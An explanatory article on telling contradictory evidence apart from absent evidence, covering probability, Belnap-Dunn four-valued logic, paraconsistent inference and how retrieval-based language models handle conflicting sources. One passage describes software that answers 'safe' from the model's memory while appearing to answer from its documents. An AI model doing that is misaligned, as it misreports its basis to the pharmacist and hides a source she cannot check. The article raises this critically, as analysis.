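# Telling contradictory evidence apart from absent evidence in AI reasoning

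## What separates contradictory evidence from absent evidence?

Contradictory evidence and absent evidence are different grounds for doubting a claim. Evidence is contradictory, or in conflict, when some of the available information supports the claim and some supports its denial. Evidence is absent when the available information supports neither, a condition often called ignorance. Philosophers of probability have discussed the difference for about a century, and logicians and statisticians have built formal systems that keep the two apart. The difference has become more important in practice now that AI systems answer questions from documents. These systems often express doubt as a single number or stock phrase, which can be the same whether their sources disagree or they have no sources.

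Take the claim "drug A is safe to take with drug B", and suppose that a pharmacist's software checks it against four different sets of documents. (The letter B in the table stands for "both" and has no connection with drug B.)

| What the documents contain | Evidence state | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| A trial that found no harmful interaction | T: support only | Accept the claim, as firmly as the trial allows |
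| Case reports of patients who bled after taking both drugs | F: denial only | Reject the claim, as firmly as the reports allow |
| The trial and the case reports together | B: both | Weigh the sources against each other |
| Leaflets on each drug alone, with nothing on the combination | N: neither | Look for a source that covers the combination |

A probability describes the situation well enough when all the documents point one way, but less well for the mixed set (trial plus case reports) and the silent set (leaflets only), because it can be the same for both. Suppose the software starts at even odds, a probability of 0.5 that the combination is safe. The trial's result is four times as likely if the combination is safe as if it is harmful, so the odds rise to 4 to 1 and the probability to 0.8. The case reports are equally strong in the opposite direction, so they bring the probability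 back to 0.5. The silent set also ends at 0.5, because the leaflets don't change the odds.

A pharmacist who sees only the 0.5 cannot tell whether the sources conflict or contain no evidence on the question. If they conflict, the pharmacist can look for the reason. Perhaps the patients who bled were older than those in the trial, or took a higher dose. If there is no evidence to examine, it is more useful to search again or call the manufacturer. The 0.5 also hides the report of actual harm in the conflicting sources, which most patients would want to hear about before taking both drugs. Confidence scores computed from a model's outputs, such as entropy, risk losing the same information whenever they reduce the evidence to one figure.

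Some AI systems already treat missing information as a separate problem with its own remedy. *INFOGATHERER* (2026) presents one such system for incomplete medical and legal questions. In its leading example, a user writes only "I have a sore throat and cough", which could mean allergy, flu or COVID. The system retrieves passages from medical guidelines, works out which missing fact would narrow the possibilities most, and asks whether the user has lost their sense of smell. It could not have learned the answer from the guidelines, however carefully it compared them.

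### Balance and weight

The economist John Maynard Keynes drew a closely related distinction in 1921, in a chapter called "The Weight of Arguments". He wrote that new evidence may raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but either way it adds to the amount of evidence, which he called weight. The philosopher James Joyce returned to the idea in 2005, contrasting the weight of evidence, meaning how much there is, with its balance, meaning how far it favours one side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains the contrast with two coins. One coin landed heads in about fifty of a hundred tosses. Nobody has tossed the other, and its bias is unknown. A reasonable person may put the chance of heads at 0.5 for each coin, but only the estimate for the first coin has any weight.

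The forecasts for the two coins respond differently to new evidence. If every possible bias counts as equally likely at the start, one more head raises the forecast for the tossed coin from 0.5 to about 0.505, and the forecast for the untossed coin from 0.5 to 0.667. Defenders of ordinary probability cite the tossed coin's greater resilience in reply to Joyce. They argue that the way a probability would respond to further evidence already contains the information about weight. They are right about that, but the pharmacist's screen shows only the current probability, so the pharmacist can't see how resilient it is unless someone reports it.

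We also cannot identify conflicting evidence by its weight alone. Suppose one witness swears that a coin favours heads and another, equally reliable, swears that it favours tails. The probability of heads is again 0.5, and this time there is evidence behind it. The hundred recorded tosses also support a probability of 0.5, but they all fit one conclusion, that the coin is roughly fair, whereas the witnesses cannot both be right. Similarly, a large study might find that exactly half of all patients tolerate the drug combination. The probability that the next patient tolerates it would then be 0.5, based on plenty of evidence with no disagreement.

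One proposed fix replaces the single probability with a range. The tossed coin keeps a probability of exactly 0.5, while the untossed coin gets the whole interval from 0 to 1. The statistician Peter Walley tentatively suggested using the width of the interval to measure the weight of evidence, with a wider interval meaning less evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this fails for the two witnesses, because their disagreement may also call for a wide interval even though evidence is not lacking.

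Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, still defends measuring weight as 1 minus the width of the probability interval. Suppose one measurement puts the probability of a hypothesis between 0.01 and 0.03, a second puts it between 0.97 and 0.99, and nothing favours either method. Peden uses the philosopher Henry Kyburg's system of probability, which then assigns the interval from 0.01 to 0.99, so the weight drops from 0.98 after one measurement to 0.02 after two. Keynes would have said that the weight must rise, because the second measurement is relevant. Peden answers that relevant information can make the overall picture less clear, and borrows an example from the philosopher Brian Weatherson. Before a poker player studies her opponent, she can calculate the exact chance that he holds a straight flush (40 hands out of 2,598,960). After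 watching his face and listening to his voice, she knows more about him but may no longer be able to give an exact chance.

Peden's reply fairly describes how informative the evidence as a whole is about the hypothesis, but it is little help in working out why the evidence is so uninformative. Two flatly contradictory measurements score 0.02 and total ignorance scores 0, which is practically the same. The pharmacist needs a record with two entries, one for evidence supporting the claim and one for evidence against it. Four-valued logic and Dempster-Shafer theory both use records of roughly this kind.

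### Where conflict arises in a language model

A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Training adjusts billions of numbers called parameters, and the facts that the model can later recall are stored somewhere in them. Researchers call this store parametric knowledge. Nobody can read it like a document, and it does not cover events after training ends.

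Developers therefore often give the model text to read. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches a few passages from the web or a database, and the language model then writes its answer with those passages in its input. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the typical approach to questions on open-ended topics. The pharmacist's software could well work this way, with each of the four document sets as a possible result of the search.

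A model may also decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models abstain when they should, accepts "I don't know", a sufficiently hedged answer, or an objection to the question itself. These broad criteria suit that purpose, but they don't require the model to give a reason. "I can't say whether these drugs are safe together" would be acceptable for both the mixed set and the silent set, so the pharmacist couldn't tell from that reply which one the software had found.

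The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (2024) sorts the sources of disagreement in such a system into three kinds. Later work has largely kept this scheme. For example, *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) repeats it almost unchanged.

- *Context-memory conflict* sets the text in front of the model against its parametric knowledge. Liu and Roth (2025), in *Conflicts in Texts*, illustrate it with a document that names Matt Garman as head of Amazon Web Services from June 2024 and a model that remembers Andy Jassy in the post.
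- *Inter-context conflict* sets one supplied passage against another, as the trial and the case reports do in the drug example. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) extends this kind to AI agents, where a stored memory and a stored procedure may give opposite instructions.
- *Intra-memory conflict* lies within the parametric knowledge itself, and shows up when a model gives different answers to the same question in different words.

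Inter-context conflict matches the state "both". The other two kinds need more care, because an evidence state always belongs to a particular body of information. Suppose the search returns only the leaflets, but the model learned in training that the two drugs are safe together. The evidence state is then "neither" for the documents alone and "support only" for the documents and memory combined. Software presented as answering from its documents should report the gap. If it answers "safe" instead, it is relying on the model's memory without disclosing it, and the pharmacist cannot check that source.

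A model that answers "safe" to one wording of a question and "unsafe" to another may have learned both claims from its training text, which would be an intra-memory conflict. It may also have learned nothing on the subject and be guessing each time, so varied answers alone do not establish a conflict. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes intra-memory conflict mainly to contradictions in the training data, and counted only two notable earlier studies of it, compared with numerous studies of context-memory conflict.

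### Conditions that resemble the two states

An ambiguous question can make sources seem to conflict when they don't. If "drug B" is a brand name for one compound in France and another in Canada, a French leaflet may permit the combination and a Canadian one forbid it, and both are correct. Asking which product the patient has resolves the apparent conflict. In their survey, Liu and Roth give the example of George Washington's occupation, where one source describes the president and another a jazz trombonist born in 1907. They report that over half of the natural questions in AmbigQA, a dataset built to study the problem, were ambiguous.

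Researchers don't consistently separate ambiguity from contradiction. Liu and Roth list ambiguity and contradictory evidence as separate origins of "factual conflict". *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) includes ambiguity and differences in granularity (how finely a source describes something) among its six types of conflict. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict definition, under which a claim is in conflict when at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. Yet 291 of the 1,280 conflicting examples in its benchmark come from a dataset of ambiguous questions, such as one about the population of Cleveland, Wisconsin, where documents may give figures from different years. A score for "handling conflict" may therefore partly measure whether a model recognizes that a question has two readings.

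A false premise more often resembles absent evidence than contradictory evidence. For example, someone might ask what patients should take now that regulators have withdrawn drug A, when no regulator has withdrawn it. A search for the replacement finds nothing, and more searching won't help because the premise is false, so the right reply is to correct it.

Vague terms cause a different problem. Two reviewers may agree that one patient in twenty becomes drowsy on the combination, and still disagree about whether to call it "safe". Their thresholds for safety differ, so neither another trial nor a closer look at their credentials would settle the matter. Vague evidence also differs from unspecific evidence, which leaves many possibilities open. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's coin examples, a bias of "about 2/3" is vague but specific, while a bias "somewhere between 2/3 and 1"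 has exact limits but is unspecific.

In the last case, an omission is itself evidence. If an airport's timetable lists every departure and shows no flight to Oslo on Tuesday, a traveller can conclude that there is none. Database designers call this the closed-world assumption, under which anything missing from the record is treated as false. Likewise, if a register reliably listed every known dangerous drug interaction, the absence of drugs A and B from it would support the claim that the pair has no known danger. The leaflets in the silent set come with no guarantee of completeness, so their omissions leave the question open. A system therefore has to determine whether a record is complete before it draws a conclusion from a gap.

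### How often a search returns conflict

According to *ConflictScore*, 25% of unambiguous open-domain questions (questions on any topic, with no document supplied) retrieve contradictory evidence. The figure comes from Liu, Ning and colleagues, who ran 1,510 questions that AmbigQA labels unambiguous through Google and kept up to ten results for each. An annotator read the snippets Google displayed for each question and noted whether they suggested more than one answer. The rate of contradiction was around 20% for questions beginning with "who" and almost 40% for those beginning with "how". In one example, a search for the date of Kendrick Lamar's first album returned July 2011, June 2003 and the end of the 2010s.

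In the original study, Liu, Ning and colleagues count a conflict whenever two snippets, each read alone, lead to different answers, a standard they describe as looser than logical contradiction. A snippet only has to seem to contain an answer. Only one annotator judged each question, and when one of the researchers rechecked 50 of them, agreement on whether a conflict existed was moderate to good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.615, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Snippets are also short, and the full pages might reveal disagreements that the excerpts leave out. The 25% is best read as the share of plain factual questions for which a first page of search results offers rival answers. Strict contradiction within those snippets is probably rarer.

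Even so, rival answers are common enough that a retrieval system will encounter them daily, and counting how many results support each answer will often fail to resolve them. The annotators most often said they chose an answer because it had the most support, and less often cited the source's reputation or their own common sense. But one answer had the support of at least half the results in only 29% of the conflicting cases.

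The study reports no matching figure for absent evidence. It did not cover unanswerable questions, and its experiments excluded every question for which the annotators had found no correct answer in the snippets.

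## How does four-valued logic record the two states?

In the mid-1970s the American philosopher Nuel Belnap asked how a question-answering computer should reason when the people who supply its information make mistakes. The computer would draw conclusions from many informants' reports, and sooner or later one informant would assert something that another denied, perhaps without either noticing. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so two conflicting entries about a drug would let the computer derive any claim about train times. Belnap proposed a logic with four values instead of the usual two, using a semantics that the logician J. Michael Dunn published in 1976.

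*A capacity-based framework encompassing Belnap–Dunn logic for reasoning about multisource information* (Ciucci and Dubois, 2019) describes the limited task Belnap gave his computer. Each source declares a simple claim (one with no "and", "or" or "not" inside it) true, declares it false, or is silent about it. The computer stores these declarations without interpreting them and never deletes one. The pharmacist's software from the drug example has a harder job, because it must decide whether a page of medical prose asserts that the combination is safe before Belnap's logic can be applied.

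### Two marks for each claim

The computer keeps two yes/no marks for every simple claim. "Told true" is on if at least one source has asserted the claim, and "told false" is on if at least one source has denied it. The four possible combinations are the four evidence states.

| Value | Told true? | Told false? | Value of the denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | yes | no | F |
| F | no | yes | T |
| B | yes | yes | B |
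| N | no | no | N |

Dunn represented the same four values as sets. T contains only "true", F contains only "false", B contains both, and N is empty. A computer can store each value in two bits. The told-true and told-false marks are independent, whereas a probability of 0.8 for a claim forces a probability of 0.2 for its denial.

The last column of the table shows negation, which swaps the two marks. Anyone who asserts "this combination is not safe" denies "this combination is safe", and vice versa, so T becomes F and F becomes T. B and N stay the same because their two marks match. For example, sources that conflict over whether a combination is safe also conflict over whether it is unsafe.

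For "p and q", the compound gets the told-true mark only if both parts have it, and the told-false mark if either part has it, since anyone who denies one half denies the whole. For "p or q" the rules are reversed. One told-true part is enough to mark the compound told true, but both parts must be told false before the compound is. Suppose p is T and q is B. Both are told true, so "p and q" is told true, and q is told false, so "p and q" is also told false. The result is B. Working through every pair in this way gives the same results as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth Values* (2010) lists for Belnap and Dunn's logic:

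| and | T | F | B | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | T | F | B | N |
| **F** | F | F | F | F |
| **B** | B | F | B | F |
| **N** | N | F | F | N |

| or | T | F | B | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | T | T | T | T |
| **F** | T | F | B | N |
| **B** | T | B | B | T |
| **N** | T | N | T | N |

These tables contain two three-valued logics. Deleting the row and column for B leaves Stephen Kleene's logic, which allows gaps but no conflicts. Deleting those for N instead leaves Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox, which allows conflicts but no gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the two have identical tables when the middle value has the same name in both. They differ only in that Priest's logic counts a claim with the middle value as acceptable in an argument and Kleene's doesn't. A system with a single "undecided" value therefore computes in the same way whether "undecided"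 means too much evidence or too little. To distinguish the two, it needs both values and a rule for combining them.

### The truth order and the information order

Belnap ranked the four values in two different ways.

| Order | Lowest | In between, unranked against each other | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | F | B and N | T |
| Information | N | T and F | B |

The truth order ranks the four values from false, which a speaker would least like to hear about a claim, to true, which the speaker would most like to hear. This order determines the truth tables for "and" and "or". "And" gives the highest value that ranks at or below the values of both parts, and "or" gives the lowest value that ranks at or above them.

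The information order ranks values by how much information the sources have supplied, whether it supports truth or falsity. One value is lower than another if its marks are a subset of the other's. N is at the bottom because "it gives no information at all" (Belnap, quoted by Ciucci and Dubois), and B is at the top because it gives too much.

A new report can only switch a mark on, so it moves a claim up the information order or leaves it where it is. Before the pharmacist's software has read anything relevant, "drug A is safe to take with drug B" has the value N. The software then reads the trial that found no harmful interaction, and the claim rises to T. When it reads the case reports of bleeding, the claim rises to B. If it had read the case reports first, the claim would have gone through F and still ended at B. In the truth order, the claim instead rises from N to T and then falls to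 B, so a single ranking could not represent both information and truth.

Compound claims behave the same way, in that adding marks to the parts can add marks to the whole but never remove one. Belnap made this a condition on his tables, borrowing it from the computer scientist Dana Scott's work on computing results by successive approximation.

Once a claim has reached B, though, further reports don't change its value. Eleven large trials against one doubtful case report get the same value as one against one, so the value records that there is a conflict but not how one-sided it is. If a journal withdraws the trial, the claim should drop from B to F unless another trial also supports the told-true mark, and the two bits don't record whether one does. Software that must handle retractions has to keep a list of sources for each mark and recompute the value.

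### What happens when conflict meets silence

The strangest entries in the tables are those that combine B with N. Suppose the pharmacist's patient takes drug A and may also need drugs B and C. The software has the trial and the case reports on A with B, but nothing on A with C. The last two rows below combine the claims about these two pairs. Taking all three drugs together would be a separate claim with its own evidence.

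| Claim | Told true? | Told false? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is safe with B | yes, by the trial | yes, by the case reports | B |
| A is safe with C | no | no | N |
| A is safe with B *and* A is safe with C | no | yes | F |
| A is safe with B *or* A is safe with C | yes | no | T |

Joining the disputed claim and the unexamined one with "and" gives F, while joining them with "or" gives T. The "and" claim is marked told false because the case reports contradict its first half. It isn't marked told true, because no source supports its second half. The "or" claim is marked told true because the trial supports its first half. It isn't marked told false, because no source contradicts its second half.

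Each step is sensible as bookkeeping, but a pharmacist who sees only the result is badly informed. The F looks the same as the F she would get if every source agreed that A and B cause bleeding. It hides a favourable trial worth weighing against the case reports, and a gap about drug C that a call to the manufacturer might fill. If the patient needs only B or C and the pharmacist asks whether at least one is compatible with A, the software returns T, which is more dangerous. The only support for it is a trial that other evidence contradicts, and the pharmacist can't tell from the T that patients bled.

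Nine of the sixteen cells in the "and" table contain F, including two where neither part is F. The same can happen in longer claims. A patient on ten drugs has 45 pairs to check. If 43 pairs are T, one is B and one is N, then "every pair is safe" is F, although no single pair is F. The remedy is to report the values of the simple claims alongside the compound's value, and to treat the compound's value as a summary that may have lost the reason for doubt.

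### Adding degrees, and passing reports on

Two marks cannot express strong support with slight opposition. The generalization that can is due to the computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg, who introduced a structure called a bilattice. As *Some Useful 16-Valued Logics* explains, a bilattice is roughly a set of values with two orders, each forming a lattice of its own, and Belnap's four values are the smallest interesting example. (In a lattice, any two values have a greatest value below both and a least value above both.)

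Fitting's *Bilattices and the Semantics of Logic Programming* (1989) describes bilattices as sets of truth values that allow for missing or conflicting information, with some examples built on probabilities. Fitting also worked out how a logic program, a list of if-then rules that a computer runs, can use any bilattice for its values. Ofer Arieli and Arnon Avron later studied inference on bilattices in general and found that, for the most useful bilattice-based logics, Belnap's four values are enough to determine which arguments are valid.

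A simple bilattice replaces each yes/no mark with a number from 0 to 1. Suppose one claim has support 0.8 and opposition 0.6 because a good trial and some fairly good case reports disagree. Another has 0.1 and 0.1 because the software found only a stray remark on each side. The pairs show that the first claim is contested and the second barely examined. Subtracting opposition from support would hide this difference, because the results, 0.2 and 0, are close. "And" takes the smaller of the two supports and the larger of the two oppositions, and "or" does the opposite. Here "and" gives (0.1, 0.6), which is close to a plain F, and "or" gives (0.8, 0.1), which is close to a plain T. So using degrees makes the odd result less extreme but doesn't remove it. It also doesn't settle where the numbers come from or how to combine reports of unequal reliability, which Dempster-Shafer theory treats in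 more detail.

A different extension is needed when computers of Belnap's kind report to one another. If a hospital's central computer queries two pharmacies about the same drug pair, one pharmacy's computer might answer B and the other N. Merging the two marks gives B, which loses the record that one pharmacy found nothing. To keep that information, the hospital's computer can record which of the four answers it has received. There are 16 possible collections of answers, counting the empty one, so it needs 16 values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values*, a third computer that received reports from the hospital's would need 2 to the power of 16, or 65,536. The additional values record in more detail who reported what, but the rules of valid inference stay the same as for Belnap's four values.

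The value N covers both questions that nobody has studied yet and questions that nobody can ever answer, such as what dose a patient took in 1987 if the only record has burned. Basu (2026), in *How a computer might think*, reads N as "not known yet" and adds a fifth value for what cannot be known. This distinction matters in deciding what to do next, since looking for another source is worthwhile only in the first case. The two marks cannot show which case applies, because the documents lack evidence in both. Somebody has to know why the evidence is missing.

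### Are conflict and ignorance truth values at all?

In *On Ignorance and Contradiction Considered as Truth-Values* (2008), the French computer scientist Didier Dubois argued that Belnap's logic confuses truth values with states of information. Suppose "safe" means that fewer than one patient in a thousand bleeds on the combination. The claim that the combination is safe is then either true or false, whatever anyone has found out. Ignorance and conflicting reports are states of the pharmacist's or the software's information, not additional truth values of the claim.

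The usual test is the statement "p or not p". If p is unknown, p and its negation both have the value N, and the table gives N for the whole statement. But the combination is either safe or not safe, so we know the statement is true without consulting a source. Ciucci and Dubois point out that Belnap and Dunn's logic has no tautologies, which are statements that hold whatever the values of their parts.

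Changing the table would not help. Suppose p is "A is safe with B" and q is "A is safe with C", and both are unknown. Then "p or q" should be unknown, because both might be false, but "p or not p" should be true. In each case the software combines N with N, and a table can give only one answer for that pair. *Degrees of truth, Ill-Known sets and contradiction* concludes more generally that ignorance and contradiction cannot be processed "in a truth-functional manner", which means computing the value of the whole from the values of the parts alone.

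The same failure affects any reasoning by cases, so it matters even though no pharmacist asks whether a combination is safe or not safe. Suppose the software has no information on whether a patient is pregnant, and the guideline permits drug A both for patients who are pregnant and for those who aren't. The claim "she is pregnant and A is permitted in pregnancy" has the value N, and so does "she is not pregnant and A is permitted outside pregnancy". "Or" combines them into N, so the software requests a pregnancy test that could not affect the answer.

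One way to repair this is the method of supervaluations, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen developed in the 1960s for sentences containing names that refer to nothing. It fills the gaps with "true" and "false" in every possible combination and accepts a statement if it is true in all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "p or not p" passes this test but "p or p" does not. The pregnant patient's case also passes. The method is less attractive for conflicts, because trying both values of a disputed claim would treat it like an unexamined one and lose the distinction that the four values were introduced to record.

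Dubois prefers to keep the sources separate. He and Ciucci set out a system with two levels. The lower level contains ordinary statements that are true or false, and the upper level contains statements about whether some source supports them. The system represents each source by the set of situations the source does not rule out, and a source supports a statement if the statement is true in all of those situations. The four evidence states are then facts about the sources: some source supports p and none supports its denial, or the reverse, or both have support, or neither does. "P or not p" is true in every situation, so even a source with no information about p supports it. No source may contradict itself, so "p and not p" never has support, even when the sources disagree about p, whereas Belnap's tables would then give it the value B.

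The odd result for B and N also appears in this system, which suggests that it is not just an artefact of the tables. In an example with three sources and three simple claims, Ciucci and Dubois find that c is unknown, "a and b" is in conflict, and "a and b and c" is plainly rejected, because two of the sources rule it out and none supports it. A pharmacist using this system would still need to see the results for the parts as well as for the combination.

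The two approaches disagree more sharply when sources supply different pieces of a combined statement. If one leaflet says A is safe with B and another says A is safe with C, Belnap's tables give T for "A is safe with B and A is safe with C". In Ciucci and Dubois's system the combined statement is unknown, because neither leaflet supports it alone. Most pharmacists would side with Belnap here. They would probably prefer the other system for a hospital note that reads "the patient reacted to B or to C, but we can't tell which". This note supports an "or" statement without supporting either half, and Belnap's basic set-up cannot record it because it accepts reports on simple claims only.

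Wansing and Belnap (2010), in *Generalized truth values*, replied to the original objection, and Dubois (2010) answered them in the same issue of the journal, in *Author's response to Wansing and Belnap's Generalized truth-values*. The most natural defence of the four values relies on the word "told". *Some Useful 16-Valued Logics* glosses N as "told neither falsity nor truth", and *Remarks on Semantic Information and Logic* distinguishes "informational told values" from metaphysical values, which are features of how things are. On this reading, the N for "p or not p" correctly records that the computer has received no report about p, without casting doubt on the statement itself.

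This defence works, but it has a drawback. The tables go beyond what anyone has reported, since they give T to the statement about the two leaflets although no source has made it. If a computer may draw that conclusion by combining two reports, it is fair to ask why it may not also conclude "p or not p", which requires no report. A defender can consistently reply that the value of a compound summarizes what the reports contribute, and that they contribute nothing to a tautology. But then the value describes the reports, while a pharmacist deciding whether her patient may take the drug needs to know about the patient.

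Dubois's objection therefore succeeds against using the tables to decide what is true, but it does not apply to the two marks on each simple claim. He accepts the distinction between absent and contradictory evidence. *Uncertainty Theories, Degrees of Truth and Epistemic States* (Dubois, 2011) lists lack of information and conflicting testimony as separate origins of uncertainty, and his system with Ciucci gives simple claims the same four states as Belnap's.

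The tables are also fast. They need one lookup for each "and", "or" and "not", while trying every way of filling twenty gaps means examining 1,048,576 situations unless the software finds a shortcut. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whenever Kleene's tables give T or F, every way of filling the gaps gives the same answer. So when no sources conflict, the software can use the tables first and run the longer check only if they give N. This guarantee fails once the record contains the value B. For example, the tables gave T for "A is safe with B or A is safe with C" by combining a disputed claim with one that had no evidence, but the statement is false if the case reports are right and drug C turns out to be harmful too.

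## What can be inferred from contradictory premises?

Belnap wanted to stop his computer from deriving claims about train times from conflicting claims about a drug. In classical logic, this derivation takes four lines. Let p be "drug A is safe with drug B" and let q be "the last train leaves at noon".

1. p (from the trial).
2. p or q (from line 1, because one true half makes an "or" statement true).
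3. Not p (from the case reports).
4. q (from lines 2 and 3, because line 3 rules out the first half of line 2).

No source mentioned trains, and the same four lines would prove that the last train does *not* leave at noon. Logicians call this explosion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) defines a logic as explosive if any contradiction entails any conclusion, and as paraconsistent otherwise. According to the encyclopedia, William of Soissons discovered the argument in the twelfth century, and the Cologne School resisted it in the late fifteenth century by rejecting the disjunctive syllogism, the inference in line 4 from "p or q" and "not p" to q.

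It is also invalid in Belnap and Dunn's logic, where an inference is valid if the conclusion is told true (T or B) whenever all the premises are. To find the invalid line, give p the value B, since the sources conflict, and q the value F.

| Statement | Value | At least told true? |
|---|---|---|
| p | B | yes |
| p or q | B | yes |
| not p | B | yes |
| q | F | no |

The step from p to "p or q" is sound, because whenever p is marked told true, so is "p or q". The disjunctive syllogism, which infers q from "p or q" and "not p", fails because both premises are at least told true here and q isn't. It normally works because "not p" rules out p, so only q can make "p or q" true. But here p is still marked told true after it is denied, and "p or q" is marked told true only because p is.

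### Three logics, and what each leaves out

Kleene's logic (K3) and Priest's Logic of Paradox (LP) each have only one value besides T and F. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* compares them with Belnap and Dunn's logic and with classical logic.

| Logic | Values | Acceptable values | Explosion | Disjunctive syllogism | "p or not p" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | T, F | T | valid | valid | always acceptable |
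| K3 | T, F, N | T | valid | valid | can fail |
| LP | T, F, B | T, B | invalid | invalid | always acceptable |
| Belnap-Dunn | T, F, B, N | T, B | invalid | invalid | can fail |

Explosion, the rule that a contradiction entails every statement, is valid in K3 only because p and "not p" can never both have the value T, so there can be no counterexample. A program built on K3 therefore never ends up deriving every statement from a contradiction, but it also cannot accept two conflicting reports.

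Suppose a developer builds the pharmacist's software on K3. The trial and the case reports conflict, so the software must give the claim K3's only undecided value, N. It accepts neither the claim nor its denial and draws no conclusions from the patients who bled, just as if it had found only the leaflets. Software built on LP makes the opposite mistake. It must give the value B to a drug pair that nobody has studied, so it accepts both that the pair is safe and that it is unsafe, with no document to support either. Neither program can distinguish contradictory evidence from absent evidence, because each uses one value for both.

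In Belnap and Dunn's logic, a contradiction doesn't entail every statement, but the logic gives little guidance on what to believe. Přenosil, in *Reasoning with Inconsistent Information*, points out that it allows "p and not p" to be inferred from the separate premises "p" and "not p", although people who hear two conflicting sources don't conclude that both are right. The pharmacist, for example, won't conclude that the combination is both safe and unsafe.

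### The price

Losing the disjunctive syllogism also blocks inferences from undisputed information. Suppose a hospital note attributes a patient's rash to drug C or drug D, and an allergy test then rules out drug C. A nurse would conclude that drug D caused the rash. Belnap and Dunn's logic does not allow this inference, even though nobody disputes the note or the test, because a valid rule has to work in every case and this one fails when the sources on drug C conflict.

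Many if-then rules also stop working. Logicians often read "if p then q" as "not p or q", which makes modus ponens, the step from p and "if p then q" to q, a form of disjunctive syllogism. Antunes and Rodrigues (2024), in *On Universally Free First-Order Extensions of Belnap-Dunn's Four-Valued Logic*, count the lack of a conditional that supports modus ponens as a drawback of the logic. They add a separate conditional from the logician David Nelson's system N4. This restores modus ponens even for disputed premises, which is not always desirable. If sources conflict over whether a patient has kidney disease, the rule "if the patient has kidney disease, halve the dose" still produces an instruction to halve the dose, with no sign of the dispute.

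### Getting ordinary inference back

Logicians have therefore looked for ways to reason classically wherever the data are clean. A small database shows how they work.

1. A is safe with B (the trial).
2. A is not safe with B (the case reports).
3. A is not safe with B, or the patient may take both (a hospital rule).
4. The rash came from C or from D (the hospital note).
5. The rash did not come from C (the allergy test).

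We should be able to infer from lines 4 and 5 that D caused the rash. We should not use lines 1 and 3 to decide whether the patient may take A and B together, because line 2 contradicts line 1.

*Logics of formal inconsistency*, which grew out of the Brazilian logician Newton da Costa's work, add a consistency operator that turns a claim p into a second claim, "p is consistent", meaning roughly that p behaves classically. Adding this premise makes the disjunctive syllogism valid again, so we may infer q from "p or q", "not p" and "p is consistent". The database contains a denial that C caused the rash and no assertion that it did, so the software marks "C caused the rash" as consistent and infers that D was the cause. The database contains both an assertion and a denial that A is safe with B, so the software does not mark that claim as consistent and does not infer that the patient may take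 both.

The mark has to be provisional. If a second allergy test implicates C, the software must withdraw both the mark and its conclusion about D. With the four-valued tables, the software never has to withdraw a mark, since a new report can only add marks to a compound claim.

The philosophers Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed a different method in 1970, using *maximal consistent subsets*. Each is a consistent set of lines to which no other line can be added without creating a contradiction. The database has two, one without line 1 and one without line 2, and we can apply classical logic within each.

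| Claim | Lines 1, 3, 4, 5 | Lines 2, 3, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| D caused the rash | follows | follows |
| The patient may take A and B | follows | open |
| A is safe with B | follows | its denial follows |
| A is safe with C | open | open |

A cautious reasoner accepts only what follows from every subset, which here includes the claim about D but not the permission to take both drugs. However, this rule gives the same result, "not accepted", for the safety of A with B, where the sources conflict, and for the safety of A with C, where there are no sources. The table distinguishes the two cases because one subset supports the safety of A with B and the other supports its denial, while neither contains any information about A with C. Software that uses this method should report whether any subset supports the claim or its denial, along with the result.

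The two methods can give different results when a conflict involves more than two lines. Suppose another test clears drug D as well. Neither drug has both an assertion and a denial recorded against it, so software that checks one claim at a time will mark both claims as consistent. It then infers from lines 4 and 5 that D caused the rash, which contradicts the new test. Because the claim about D was marked as consistent, this contradiction causes explosion again. Maximal consistent subsets avoid this because each subset omits one of the three lines, which leaves the cause of the rash open.

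These methods also have drawbacks. Each independent pair of contradictory lines doubles the number of subsets, so ten pairs produce 1,024. The result also depends on how the information was divided into lines. If line 1 were "A is safe with B and with E", dropping it would also discard the undisputed finding about E.

*Formal argumentation*, in the version that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995, records which arguments attack which. The trial and the case reports attack each other, so a cautious reasoner accepts neither. If an audit then finds that the patients in the trial never took drug B, the audit attacks the trial and nothing attacks the audit, so the reasoner rejects the trial's argument and accepts the case reports. The pharmacist does something similar when she looks for the reason behind a conflict. Formal argumentation also distinguishes a deadlock between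 two arguments from a question on which nobody has offered an argument.

### Language models given inconsistent premises

Language models don't follow any of these logics by design, so researchers have to test what they do with contradictory premises. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) gave ten models contradictory directions between fictional places. The models had to work out where one place lay relative to another, or answer "INCONSISTENT" if they found a contradiction. OpenAI's GPT-4o reported the contradiction in 15% of 380 such problems. Two models trained to reason at length before answering did better, with DeepSeek-R1 at 58% and OpenAI's o4-mini at about 99%.

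Newer models have superseded all of those tested. The test also had no consistent problems, so a model that always answered "INCONSISTENT" would have scored 100%. The 380 problems may be less varied than their number suggests, because 380 is exactly the number of ordered pairs among 20 places, and the study uses a fictional map of 20 places elsewhere.

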